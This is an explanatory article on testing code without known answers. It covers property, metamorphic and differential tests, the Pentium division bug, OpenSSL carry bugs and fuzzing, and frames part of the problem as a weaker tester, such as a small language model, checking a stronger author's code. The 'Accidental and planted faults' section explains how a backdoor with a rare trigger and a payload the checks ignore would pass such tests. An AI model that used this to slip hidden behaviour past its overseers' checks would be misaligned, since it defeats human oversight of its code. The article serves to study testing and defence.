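# Rare-trigger bugs and deliberate backdoors that property, metamorphic and differential tests miss

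## How tests without known answers work and why rare errors escape them

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the output is correct. Testers call whatever decides this the oracle. It can be a table of right answers, an older program that everyone trusts, or a person who works out the answer by hand. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models take part in the oracle, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, the oracle has to establish that 1900 was not a leap year before the test can pass.

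For most real programs, nobody knows the expected results in advance, and working them out takes a lot of work. This is the oracle problem. In *Differential Testing for Software*, an account of testing compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman (1998) considered it the ugliest problem in testing, because the complexity that makes people want tests also makes the expected results impractical to know.

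The problem gets worse when the tester is less capable than the code's author. A junior engineer reviewing a specialist's numerical library, or a small language model checking code from a larger one, may be unable to compute the right answers at all. A weaker tester can still check whether the output obeys a general rule, whether the outputs on two related inputs are consistent, or whether a second program gives the same result. These oracle-light checks need no known right answers, and they find many bugs. But a program that is wrong on only a tiny part of its possible inputs, whether by accident or because someone planted the fault, can pass thousands of them.

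### Three kinds of check on one sorting function

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug-finding by language models, shows a faulty function for sorting a list of integers in ascending order. It uses quicksort, taking the first element as the "pivot", sorting the smaller and larger elements separately, and joining the three parts. But it drops any other elements equal to the pivot, so it correctly returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2] but returns [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], losing one of the 3s.

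A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every input, and code called a generator produces many inputs to test it on. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced the method in *QuickCheck* as a small tool for the programming language Haskell. For sorting, two rules are enough. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The tester can check both rules without knowing the correct output. For example, a sort that drops duplicates breaks the second rule on [3, 1, 3].

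Only one output satisfies both sorting rules, so together they amount to a full oracle. Most rules are looser. One of the laws that Claessen and Hughes give for a function that reverses lists is that reversing twice restores the original, but a function that returns every list unchanged also obeys that law.

A metamorphic test runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the report that introduced the technique, uses the example of shortest paths in a network whose links run both ways. Confirming that a path is the shortest is hard in a large network, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, which is easy to check. For sorting, an obvious relation is that shuffling the input must leave the output unchanged. The faulty quicksort satisfies this relation on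 every list, because it always returns the distinct elements in order. A less obvious relation is that adding a second copy of an element already in the list must make the output one element longer. The faulty quicksort violates this relation on every non-empty list.

A differential test compares the outputs of two programs that should agree on the same input. McKeeman fed machine-generated C programs to several compilers and looked for differences, which took more computer time but less human judgment. A tester of the quicksort could run it beside a slow, simple sorting routine. If only one answer is right and the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. But some inputs have several right answers. McKeeman notes that the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers may differ and both be correct. Likewise, two correct programs that sort customers by age may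 put people of the same age in different orders.

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, since two programs may share a mistake. Mughal and Bilal rank possible references from most to least independent: a separately developed reference implementation, a comparison among existing implementations, and a consensus among several programs written by one language model. Their ranking is conceptual and unmeasured, but it matters for a weaker tester, whose easiest source of a second program is often the author of the first. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli that predates language models, questions the assumption that separately programmed versions of a system fail independently.

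### What it takes to catch a fault

A test catches a fault only if its input triggers the fault and its check rejects the wrong output. The inputs that trigger a fault make up its trigger region. For the quicksort, this region is the set of lists with a repeated element.

Testing theory divides the process into smaller steps. In the model used in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), execution reaches the faulty code, the fault changes the program's internal state, and the change spreads to the output. An input that causes all three is in the trigger region. A later version of the model adds that the oracle must reveal the failure. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that the oracle must check some part of the final state that is wrong. If it checks only the correct parts, the test passes.

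The quicksort bug can escape in either way. Suppose the tester checks only that the output is in ascending order. The input [3, 1, 3] is in the trigger region, and the function returns [1, 3], which passes because it is in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass too. A tester might well check only the order to save computing time, since that takes one pass through the list. According to Chen and colleagues, fully checking a sort of n elements takes time proportional to n log n, about as long as sorting the list.

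Now suppose the tester writes both rules but uses a generator that draws ten integers at random from the full 32-bit range, about 4.3 billion values. The chance that any two of them match is about 45 in 4.3 billion, or one in 95 million. The rules would reject the wrong output, but the tests almost never produce it. If the ten integers come from the range −20 to 20 instead, as in the simplest integer generator that Claessen and Hughes describe, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat and the first few tests expose the bug.

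Metamorphic tests can help here because the second input need not come from the generator. Chen and colleagues give the example of a binary search that mistakenly skips one element whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted array. It correctly finds 25 in the array 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The follow-up tests then search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, and the routine reports both as missing.

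Running more inputs can make up for a poor input generator, but it doesn't help when the check accepts wrong output. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten programs for each of several hundred small Python tasks, ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs, and looked for disagreement. They then compared the results with a known correct solution. Averaged over 16 models, disagreement exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on the MBPP benchmark and 66% on HumanEval, with no false alarms. In the remaining third, the programs agreed on wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the test for GPT-4o with 10,000 inputs, detection rose from 71% to 74% on MBPP and did not improve on HumanEval. Using fifty programs per task instead of ten raised detection above 80% on both.

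The surviving errors were not rare either. On the MBPP tasks where no disagreement appeared, a randomly chosen program still had a 19% chance, on average, of giving a wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Many inputs triggered the errors, but the check missed them because it could only compare programs that shared the same misunderstanding.

### The chance of missing a rare fault

When the check does reject wrong outputs, finding the fault depends on whether a test input falls in the trigger region. The trigger probability, p, is the chance that one input from a given generator does so. It depends on both the fault and the generator. For the quicksort, p is one in 95 million with one generator and about 70% with the other.

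One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the generator draws each input independently, all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p for small p, the tester needs about 3/p tests. Valentin and colleagues prove a theorem containing the same expression, for the number of samples needed to find a disagreement between programs.

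| Trigger probability | Chance that 100 tests miss | Chance that 200 tests miss | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 3,000,000 |

The two budgets in the table are realistic. Hypothesis, the main property-based testing tool for Python, tries 100 inputs per test by default, according to its documentation page *Configuring test settings*. Jing and colleagues use 200, which they describe as the default.

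The formula assumes a check that rejects every wrong output. If the check rejects only a fraction q of them, the chance of a miss rises to (1 − pq)^n, and if q is zero, no number of tests will find the fault. The formula also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real tools do not quite work this way. QuickCheck, for example, starts with small inputs and then increases their size. Such strategies raise p for faults that appear on short lists and small numbers, where programmers often make mistakes, and lower it for faults that appear on other inputs.

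Small values of p arise easily, even with ordinary inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, using a generator that made random lists and threw away the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 49 of the lists were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had more. A random list of five numbers is rarely sorted, so the filter had removed nearly all the long lists, and only one test could have revealed a bug that needed five elements. They wrote that random testing means nothing without discussing the distribution of the test data, and they fixed the problem with a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

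Tests can similarly miss a fault because it lies deep inside a program. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) points out that the code above a deeply buried routine has already processed the values that reach it. Inputs spread evenly over the whole system may therefore give that routine the same value every time. In that case, running more inputs doesn't test the routine on any new values.

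Since n has to grow as fast as p shrinks, raising p is usually more effective than raising n. For bugs that appear only occasionally, the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) recommends building a targeted test with a much higher failure rate. But it is hard to know what to target. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) studied methods that divide the inputs into classes and sample each one. They observed that some division would expose every fault in a program, but if the right classes are the ones that contain the unknown faults, those classes are unknown too. They found that such methods work well when the classes are narrow and based on a good guess about what may fail.

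Fuzzing tests a program with very large numbers of machine-generated inputs, many of them malformed, and usually detects failures by looking for crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, so it can approach a rare trigger in stages.

Once an input fails, shrinking automatically reduces it to a smaller one that still fails. It would cut a long list that fails on the faulty quicksort down to something like [0, 0], which makes the cause easy to see.

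### What a clean run implies

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to put an upper limit on p after a run of passes. Medical researchers do this when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. With zero events among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such analyses, adds that zero events do not show that the treatment never causes the effect. For a tester, 200 passes put p below 1.5% with 95% confidence, meaning that if p were 1.5% or more, 200 straight passes would happen less than one time in twenty.

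It does not mean that the program is 95% likely to be correct. It is almost no evidence against faults with a p of 0.1%, which 200 tests miss four times out of five. Hamlet considered a similar case, in which 45 passes give 90% confidence that the program succeeds on at least 95% of inputs, and objected that 45 seemed far too few. He argued that the number should depend on the size of the program and of its input space, yet 45 passes support the same conclusion about a ten-line function and an operating system. His deeper objection was that large programs often consist of many special cases, and good behaviour in one, however often repeated, gives no information about another that different people wrote at a different time.

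When a failure could kill someone, the required failure rates are so low that Butler and Finelli judged the amount of testing excessive and statistical proof of reliability infeasible. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating a failure rate no higher than one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure.

The bound also holds only for the generator that produced the tests. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, stress that how often a fuzzer hits a bug reflects the machine's randomness, not how people use the software. For example, the quicksort would almost certainly pass a million tests on lists of ten random 32-bit integers, which would put p below three in a million, but the first user to sort a list of people's ages would probably lose some of them.

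Hamlet and Taylor saw a conflict in testing on typical inputs. Only tests that resemble daily use can justify confidence in daily use, but such tests may seldom trigger a failure. A tester worried about a rare and harmful fault needs the unusual inputs that do trigger failures, even though passing those tests doesn't yield a simple percentage for reliability in daily use.

### Accidental and planted faults

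The programmer who forgot the elements equal to the pivot did not know which generator would test the function. An accidental bug's location is therefore independent of the tests, which is why varied inputs help. Short lists, long lists, small numbers and huge ones each give a different p for the same fault, and one of these values may well be large. The independence weakens with time because earlier tests have already removed the bugs they could reach, leaving the ones they miss. Jing and colleagues account for this in their benchmark by accepting an artificial bug only if the library's own tests still pass with the bug in place, since bugs in released software have also escaped that software's tests.

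A planted fault is not independent of the tests. To show the weakness in common testing methods, Hamlet proposed that we "imagine the programmer as an antagonist" who knows the tests and adjusts the program to pass them while it remains incorrect. The programmer's advantage depends on what the tester reveals. If the tester always uses the same 200 inputs, the program can store the 200 right answers and be wrong on everything else. If the tester draws fresh inputs each time and the programmer knows only the generator, the programmer must keep p, the chance that a generated input triggers the fault, small, but can calculate how small. A fault with a p of one in 4,000 has a 95% chance of surviving 200 tests. To have the same chance of surviving a million tests, it needs a p of one in 20 million.

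If the generator picks every bit of the input at random, each further bit that the trigger requires halves p and doubles the number of tests needed, while adding almost no work for the author. For example, one extra line of code can make a sorting function misbehave only when the first element equals one particular 64-bit number. The trigger probability is then about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and at a million tests a second the tester would need about 1.7 million years for a 95% chance of hitting it. Keeping the generator secret helps little, since a particular 64-bit number is improbable under nearly any generator written without knowledge of it. To find such a trigger, a tester needs information that unguided random testing doesn't use, such as the code itself.

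A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a program, triggered by inputs that its author knows. Its payload is what it does once triggered, such as opening a login without a password or running commands that an outsider sends. The author can choose both the trigger and the payload, and so can also make sure that the check accepts the result. For example, a sorting function could copy its input to a hidden file and then return a sorted list. It would pass the property, metamorphic and differential tests described above even on inputs that trigger the backdoor, because those tests examine only the returned list.

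## Arithmetic bugs: Pentium division and OpenSSL squaring

Arithmetic is easy to check without knowing the answers in advance. Dividing one number by another and multiplying back should return the first number, apart from rounding, and two programs that square the same number should agree exactly. Yet Intel sold millions of Pentium processors that divided some rare pairs of numbers wrongly, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, contained a faulty squaring routine for ten years. Both faults were accidents. Uniformly random numbers were very unlikely to trigger either one, but other inputs that someone had a reason to try were far more likely to.

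### Division by table lookup

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, divides using a version of school long division. At each step it picks the next digit of the quotient, multiplies the divisor by that digit, subtracts the result from what remains, and moves one place along. The hard part is picking the digit. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, explains that Intel sped up division by working in base 4, which produces two binary digits per step, and by reading each quotient digit from a table built into the chip. The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit at the next step corrects for it.

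Edelman (1997) sets out the arithmetic in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. If d is the divisor, p_k is the remainder at step k and q_k is the quotient digit from the table, the next remainder is p_(k+1) = 4(p_k − q_k·d). The current digit and all later ones can account for a remainder of at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor, so the method works only while the remainder stays between −8/3·d and 8/3·d. Once it leaves that range, no choice of later digits can correct the quotient.

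The chip chooses one of the table's 2,048 entries using the first four bits of the divisor after the binary point and seven bits of the remainder. Five entries along the table's upper edge should have held 2 but held 0. When a division reaches one of them, the remainder is just under 8/3·d. The chip subtracts nothing and then multiplies the remainder by 4, which brings it to almost four times the limit.

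Intel said a script had left out the five entries when loading the table into the chip's design. Shirriff, who worked out the table's contents by examining the transistors under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. All 16 follow the line that a mistaken formula for the upper edge would produce, so Shirriff attributes the bug to a mathematical mistake and doubts Intel's explanation.

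For random numbers, about one division in nine billion hits a bad entry. If divisions used all the entries equally often, the rate would be roughly one in twelve at the chip's highest precision, where a division takes about 34 lookups, and the bug would have been easy to find. Edelman explains the gap by working backwards from a bad entry. A division can reach it only from the entry directly below, which it must have reached from the top of the region for −2 or −1. The lower bits of the remainder must also be almost as large as possible at each of these steps.

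Edelman gives a new proof of Coe and Tang's result that a division can trigger the bug only if the divisor's first four bits after the binary point match one of five patterns and the next six are all 1. Five in every 1,024 random divisors meet both conditions, and most divisions by those numbers still give the right answer.

Tim Coe, an engineer who had worked on floating-point hardware, reconstructed the fault without access to Intel's design. In *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (Coe, 1994), he started from 23 numbers that Andreas Kaiser had posted online, whose reciprocals the Pentium computed incorrectly. He saw a pattern in them and wrote a software model of the divider that predicted further failures. More than 95% of the errors came from divisors slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of these multiplied or divided by a power of two. Such divisors contain the long run of ones that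 the bug requires. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and a number just below it begins 10.11111.

About one in 47,000 possible divisors falls in these ranges. When the chip divided a random number by one of these divisors, it gave a wrong answer about once in 200,000 divisions. Multiplying the two chances gives about one in nine billion, which matches the overall rate.

One of Coe's examples can be checked without knowing the correct quotient. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 (one less than 3 × 2^20) and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835, but the faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579. Anyone with a spreadsheet or calculator program could run this check, but only after someone had found the two numbers.

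### A trillion random divisions

*How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, December 1994), a trade-press analysis, gives Intel's estimate that 1.14 in every 10^10 random pairs of dividend and divisor produce a wrong quotient. A trillion random divisions would therefore produce 114 failures on average. By the formula for missing a fault, the chance of seeing none is about 3 in 10^50. Intel compared its estimate with more than a trillion test cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

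Uniformly random tests could therefore find this bug. About 26 billion divisions give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Gwennap gives a peak speed of 220 billion divisions a day for a 100-MHz Pentium, so one chip could perform them in about three hours, plus the time needed to check the answers. Intel's own testers found the fault in mid-1994, when the chip had been on sale for about a year. Before the first chips existed, the designers could run divisions only on a simulated circuit, which is far slower.

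Better-chosen inputs would have exposed the bug in fewer divisions. Edelman points to a testing program by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on the boundaries between regions of the table, where mistakes are likely. But inputs chosen from knowledge of the design can also miss bugs. Edelman quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's observation that people who believe no division can reach certain entries will not try to write a test for them. A weaker tester who relies on the author's account of which cases are impossible will leave the same cases untested.

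### How often users would meet the bug

Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the bug public, found it while computing the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), not while testing a processor. In October 1994 Nicely noticed wrong results and traced them to 1/824,633,702,441. Three Pentium computers gave the wrong value and older machines gave the right one, so the comparison worked as a differential test. Shirriff says the divisor was prime by coincidence. It lies just below 3 × 2^38, inside one of Coe's ranges.

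Long runs of reciprocals were also a better test than random pairs. Kaiser found 23 failures among the reciprocals of about 25 billion random whole numbers, or roughly one per billion, which is about eight times Intel's rate for random pairs.

Intel and IBM then published very different estimates of how often spreadsheet users would get a wrong result. Intel used its rate for random pairs, assumed 1,000 independent divisions a day, and estimated one wrong result in 27,000 years. IBM put the chance of a wrong quotient at about one in 100 million and assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, which gives one error every 24 days. IBM suspended its sales of Pentium computers. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000 because IBM assumed 4,200 times as many divisions and a trigger probability about 100 times as high.

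IBM reasonably argued for a higher trigger probability because people do not divide random numbers. Someone who types 0.333333 for a third and multiplies it by 9 gets 2.999997, which is in the dangerous range below 3. On a computer, 4.1 − 1.1 also comes out slightly below 3, because neither decimal has an exact binary form. Coe adds that simulations of a system drifting away from an unstable balance point often divide by numbers slightly below an integer. But small whole numbers are the most common values in practice and never trigger the fault. Gwennap notes that IBM left them out, and therefore treats a probability of one in 100 million as an extreme upper limit.

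IBM's estimate of the number of divisions is harder to defend. IBM assumed 5,000 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, but recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats earlier divisions. The Pentium always gives the same answer to the same division, so repeating a division reveals nothing new. Likewise, running the same million test cases every night still tests only those million cases.

Both companies had money at stake. Intel eventually spent $475 million on replacements, and IBM sold a competing processor. Gwennap and Shirriff mostly side with Intel about ordinary users, and Shirriff thinks that only Nicely noticed the bug in real use. The lack of other reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip gave no warning of an error and more than 80% of the errors began after the sixth digit, where a spreadsheet user would be unlikely to see them. Gwennap calculates that engineering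 programs that perform up to 100 million divisions a day would get one wrong result every three months.

Both companies were describing the same faulty table, but they had assumed different input distributions, and p depends on that distribution as well as on the bug. The precision of the calculation also changes p. Single-precision results keep only 24 significant bits, so errors that begin in later bits disappear.

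| Operands | Chance of a wrong quotient | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, single precision | 1 in 30 billion | 90 billion |
| Random pairs, double precision | 1 in 9 billion | 26 billion |
| Reciprocals of random whole numbers (Kaiser) | about 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Spreadsheet operands as IBM modelled them | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

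A tester could have achieved most of this improvement without knowing about the table. Numbers just below whole numbers often cause trouble, so a generator might pick a whole number from 1 to 32, reduce it by a random amount of up to two parts in a million, and use the result as the divisor. Ten of the 32 are multiples of 3, and each of these ten equals 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 times a power of two, so nearly a third of the divisors would be dangerous. At Coe's rate, p would be about one in 640,000, and two million tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the bug.

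### A lost carry in OpenSSL

Many encryption methods use whole numbers hundreds of digits long, which do not fit into a processor's 64-bit registers. A program therefore stores each number as a list of 64-bit words and treats each word as one digit in base 2^64. To square a number with high word A and low word B, the program can use the formula (2^64·A + B)² = 2^128·A² + 2^65·AB + B². The product AB occurs twice, so computing it once and doubling the result is faster. In a longer number, the product of every pair of different words can be doubled in the same way.

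OpenSSL's squaring function, BN_sqr, adds each doubled product to a running total that is three words wide. The security company Kryptos Logic (2015) reproduces the faulty lines. A decimal version with one digit per word shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the two words are 7 and 7 and the running total is 5. Their product is 49, so the routine should add 98 and reach 103. Instead it does the following:

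1. It doubles the high digit of 49, which turns 4 into 8.
2. It doubles the low digit, which turns 9 into 18. It keeps the 8 and carries 1, so the high digit rises from 8 to 9.
3. It adds the low digit 8 to the running total of 5 and gets 13. It keeps the 3 and carries 1 to the high digit again.
4. The high digit goes from 9 to 10, but there is room for only one digit, so the routine keeps the 0 and loses the 1.

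The final total is 3. The code checks for overflow when it doubles the high digit, but not when it then adds carries to that digit. One carry can't cause an overflow, because a doubled digit is even and so at most 8. Overflow requires two carries in a row, added to a doubled digit of 8.

With 64-bit words, the product of the two words must be just below 2^127, and adding it to the running total must also produce a carry. In *Assessing and Exploiting BigNum Vulnerabilities*, a talk at the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Weinmann says the mistake had been in OpenSSL for ten years.

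OpenSSL (2015) listed the bug under the public vulnerability number CVE-2014-3570. Its advisory gives the probability that a random input produces a wrong square as 1/2^64 on the one affected 32-bit platform and 1/2^128 on the affected 64-bit platforms. These figures look too low. The product of two 64-bit words can be as large as about 2^128, and the failing products lie in a window of width 2^63, so the chance of landing in that window is roughly 1/2^65. The further carry that failure also requires happens about half the time, which makes the chance for each pair of words about 1/2^66. The same calculation for 32-bit words gives about 1/2^34.

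On a 64-bit machine, the correction makes no practical difference to someone testing with uniform inputs. Even at a billion word products a second, they would need thousands of years to have a good chance of finding the bug. The correction makes a large difference on the 32-bit platform, where about 50 billion products would be enough, which a computer can feasibly test.

Many people thought that random testing could not find such faults. Kryptos Logic called this one "unlikely to be caught by randomized testing". When a very similar carry mistake turned up in code for ed25519, a digital signature method, some people said that only an audit, in which an expert reads the code line by line, could find it.

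### Skewed random numbers

The developers of libsecp256k1, a library for signing Bitcoin transactions, found the OpenSSL bug while testing their own code. They compared its internal functions with those of other libraries. This differential test was unusual only in its generator, which produced random numbers specially formed to reach rare corner cases as well as ordinary random numbers. In one comparison the results differed, and OpenSSL's was wrong. Pieter Wuille, libsecp256k1's main author, reported the bug on 2 November 2014, and OpenSSL published a fix the following January.

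The way a generator picks inputs can greatly change how many tests are needed to find a fault. Suppose a fault appears only when two specific 64-bit words are both all ones. If the generator picks every bit at random, p is 2^−128, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 10^39 tests. If it instead makes each word all ones a quarter of the time and picks it at random otherwise, p is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and 47 tests are enough.

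With this skew, both words are still ordinary random numbers in 9/16 of the tests, so a tester needs fewer than twice as many tests to find a fault that ordinary numbers trigger. A fault that needed ten words of all ones would have a p of about one in a million, compared with 2^−640 under uniform inputs. Each further condition divides p by 4 if the generator is skewed toward it and by 2^64 if it is not.

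The words that trigger OpenSSL's real fault differ from those in the toy, but they can also be highly regular. Let one word be 63 ones followed by a zero, and let the other be a one, 62 zeros and a one. Their product is 2^127 − 2, which is inside the failing window, and the routine loses the carry whenever the lowest word of the running total is 4 or more. A uniform generator produces this pair on average once in 2^128 draws. A generator that builds words from long runs of equal bits is far more likely to produce it or a related pair, such as 62 ones and two zeros with a one, 61 zeros, a one and a zero.

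### Fuzzing for wrong answers

A wrong square does not crash the program, so a tester using a fuzzer has to add a check that stops the program when two results differ. Weinmann did this with american fuzzy lop (afl), a coverage-guided fuzzer, and rediscovered the BN_sqr bug after OpenSSL had fixed it. The test squared a number with BN_sqr, multiplied the same number by itself with OpenSSL's multiplication function, and compared the results.

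This check depends on the two functions being independent. In *bignum*, a mailing-list discussion that Zalewski (2016) started, cryptographic software developer Peter Gutmann pointed out that some multiplication routines call the squaring routine when both inputs are equal, so the test compares squaring with itself. OpenSSL's test for another arithmetic bug, CVE-2016-7055, compares only a × b with b × a, a metamorphic test that would pass if both orders gave the same wrong product. The developers of BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, mention this in BoringSSL's *bn/asm/x86_64-mont.pl* and say that they calculated the expected answer in Python.

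In the Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math* (2015), journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck describes fuzzing OpenSSL's BN_mod_exp function to look for unknown bugs. The function computes a^b mod m, the remainder when a^b is divided by m, which both RSA encryption and Diffie–Hellman key exchange depend on. The test program took a file from the fuzzer afl, used the first two bytes to decide how to split the rest into three numbers, and gave the numbers to both OpenSSL and libgcrypt, a separate encryption library. If the two answers differed, the program stopped with an error that afl could detect.

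The test exposed CVE-2015-3193, another carry mistake, in handwritten code for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors. In the failing input, b was 2, a was about 5.5 trillion, and m was hundreds of digits long. Since a² is much smaller than m, the correct answer was a² itself. The regression test that OpenSSL's developers added checks this with ordinary multiplication.

The repair that Caswell (2015) posted for the OpenSSL project in *master update* shows that somebody had already suspected the faulty line, because the addition had the comment "can this overflow?" next to it. The new code passed the carry on through seven more words and added a comment that the last one could not overflow, which was also wrong. Polyakov, in *bn/asm/x86_64-mont5.pl*, later removed that comment and added the missing carry to fix CVE-2017-3732. Google's continuous fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found the error,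 and Polyakov also credits it with finding CVE-2017-3736, another carry bug in the squaring code.

Coverage guidance may not have helped Böck find the bug. Programmers often write cryptographic code without branches so that its running time does not reveal secret keys. Every input of the same length then runs the same instructions, so coverage does not distinguish an input that almost loses a carry from any other. When Böck fuzzed OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a way of authenticating messages, afl reported only two paths, though it usually finds dozens within seconds. The second path probably came from a change in input length.

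Böck's 2017 slide deck *Fuzzing Crypto* prints several of the failing inputs, which suggest another explanation. The input that triggers the BN_sqr bug is the byte E7 repeated, with only four exceptions. The modulus m that exposed the BN_mod_exp bug is a long run of the byte 41 with one exception, followed by the byte 80, a long run of zeros and a final 05. When afl mutates a file, it tends to produce repeated patterns like these. Böck suspected that these patterns, rather than the search for new paths, were what exposed the bugs. If so, afl was accidentally acting as a skewed generator.

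A comparison of two fuzzers also supports this, but not conclusively. Böck reported in the *bignum* discussion that afl reliably found the BN_mod_exp bug after about a day. libFuzzer, a faster coverage-guided fuzzer, did not find it in several days on the same machine. Eight months later, Serebryany (2016), in *Add a fuzzer test that finds CVE-2015-3193*, added a test that let libFuzzer find it. Serebryany's build of OpenSSL also gave the fuzzer information about comparisons, divisions and memory positions inside the program. This more detailed feedback may have helped, but libFuzzer's mutations may also have changed in the meantime. Running afl's mutations without feedback would separate the two explanations. In 2017 Böck still considered it an open question why fuzzing works so well on these bugs.

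Developers can also block a failing input without fixing the bug that it exposed. When Böck reported wrong results in MatrixSSL, another encryption library, the modulus in the example had an unusual size. The developers then accepted only common sizes but didn't correct the arithmetic, so Böck had to find a second example with a standard 2,048-bit modulus.

### When the tester cannot guess the corner case

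Skewed inputs work when the tester can guess what kind of number triggers bugs. This is fairly easy for long arithmetic, because programmers repeatedly mishandle carries. Weinmann found such mistakes in OpenSSL, in the widely used arithmetic library GMP, and in ed25519 code. GMP's developers had correctly described the chance of an error in some of their own faulty routines as infinitesimally small for uniformly distributed random operands, but a tester can choose operands that make an error more likely. Gutmann drew on the same experience to write test numbers by hand, using words of all ones or all zeros with a single bit changed where it would affect a carry.

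A weaker tester can copy this method, because filling words with ones and comparing two libraries takes no skill at optimising arithmetic. The same generator also works on code that the tester cannot follow. Böck suggested also collecting every input that had ever exposed such a bug, so that people could try them on other libraries. Gutmann doubted that this would help much, because an input that breaks one implementation often depends on the exact path through its code. Generating new numbers of the same general kind partly avoids that problem.

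But some conditions, such as Gutmann's example of prime numbers, have nothing to do with runs of bits. A fuzzer rarely produces a large prime by chance, so a tester checking code that behaves differently on primes has to supply them. Yang (2019), in *possible C bugs in ecp_nistp521*, sent OpenSSL's developers several inputs on which its code for the elliptic curve P-521 seemed to return wrong answers. The words in one of them include 3fd9049d07fdc0ad and 39c5349d6a623811, which have no obvious pattern. More regular numbers might trigger the same errors, so a skewed generator might still find them, but a tester could not have relied on the appearance of known failures to design one.

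For short pieces of code, testers can replace guessing inputs with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Kryptos Logic translated the faulty step of BN_sqr into such conditions for 32-bit words and used the solver Z3 to check whether the result always equals the old total plus 2ab. Z3 immediately returned five numbers for which it does not. Their rarity did not matter because the solver works from the code instead of drawing inputs at random.

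Z3 then reported that the corrected code was right for all inputs, but a reader noticed that the conditions did not account for overflow of the three-word total. When Kryptos Logic included it, Z3 found that the corrected code also failed, on totals close to the maximum. The proof held again once the company added the assumption that the total starts below 2^95, half of its maximum. So even an exhaustive check depends on someone stating the right rule, and this one covered a few lines of code. A hardware engineer who signs as dj describes a larger effort of this kind in *Montgomery multiplication bug in OpenSSL?* (2015). By dj's account, the engineer's team decided that random tests would not reach the corner cases of similar arithmetic and set out to show that its circuits match a high-level description on every input.

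A small p for random inputs also doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs. *The PARIS256 Attack*, by Devlin and Valsorda, describes how to recover a secret key by exploiting a small carry bug in Go's standard library. *Fuzzing Crypto* describes a 1996 attack on a common shortcut for RSA signatures, in which a single signature containing an arithmetic error reveals the private key. OpenSSL judged that attackers could not exploit the BN_sqr bug in this way, because they could not control when it occurred or because no private key was involved.

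Someone who plants a fault can also avoid the corner cases that testers try. If the toy fault required two words with no visible pattern instead of two all-ones words, its p under the skewed generator would fall from 1/16 to slightly less than 2^−128.

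## Compiler bugs: random programs and the shrinking of failing inputs

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Its input is a whole program, which is much harder to generate than a pair of numbers because random text almost never forms a valid program. Compiler testers therefore built generators of valid random programs. A program that exposes a fault may be thousands of lines long, and few people could tell by reading it what it should have printed, so testers shrink it.

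### Programs with one correct output

The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, after which a program may do anything. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. A program whose output depends on any of these is no use for comparing compilers.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator of random C programs that avoid this problem. Csmith builds each program piece by piece from a grammar, picks each construct according to a table of probabilities, and discards any piece that an analysis shows might be unsafe. Where it cannot rule out a problem in advance, it adds runtime checks, such as replacing ordinary addition with a function that prevents overflow.

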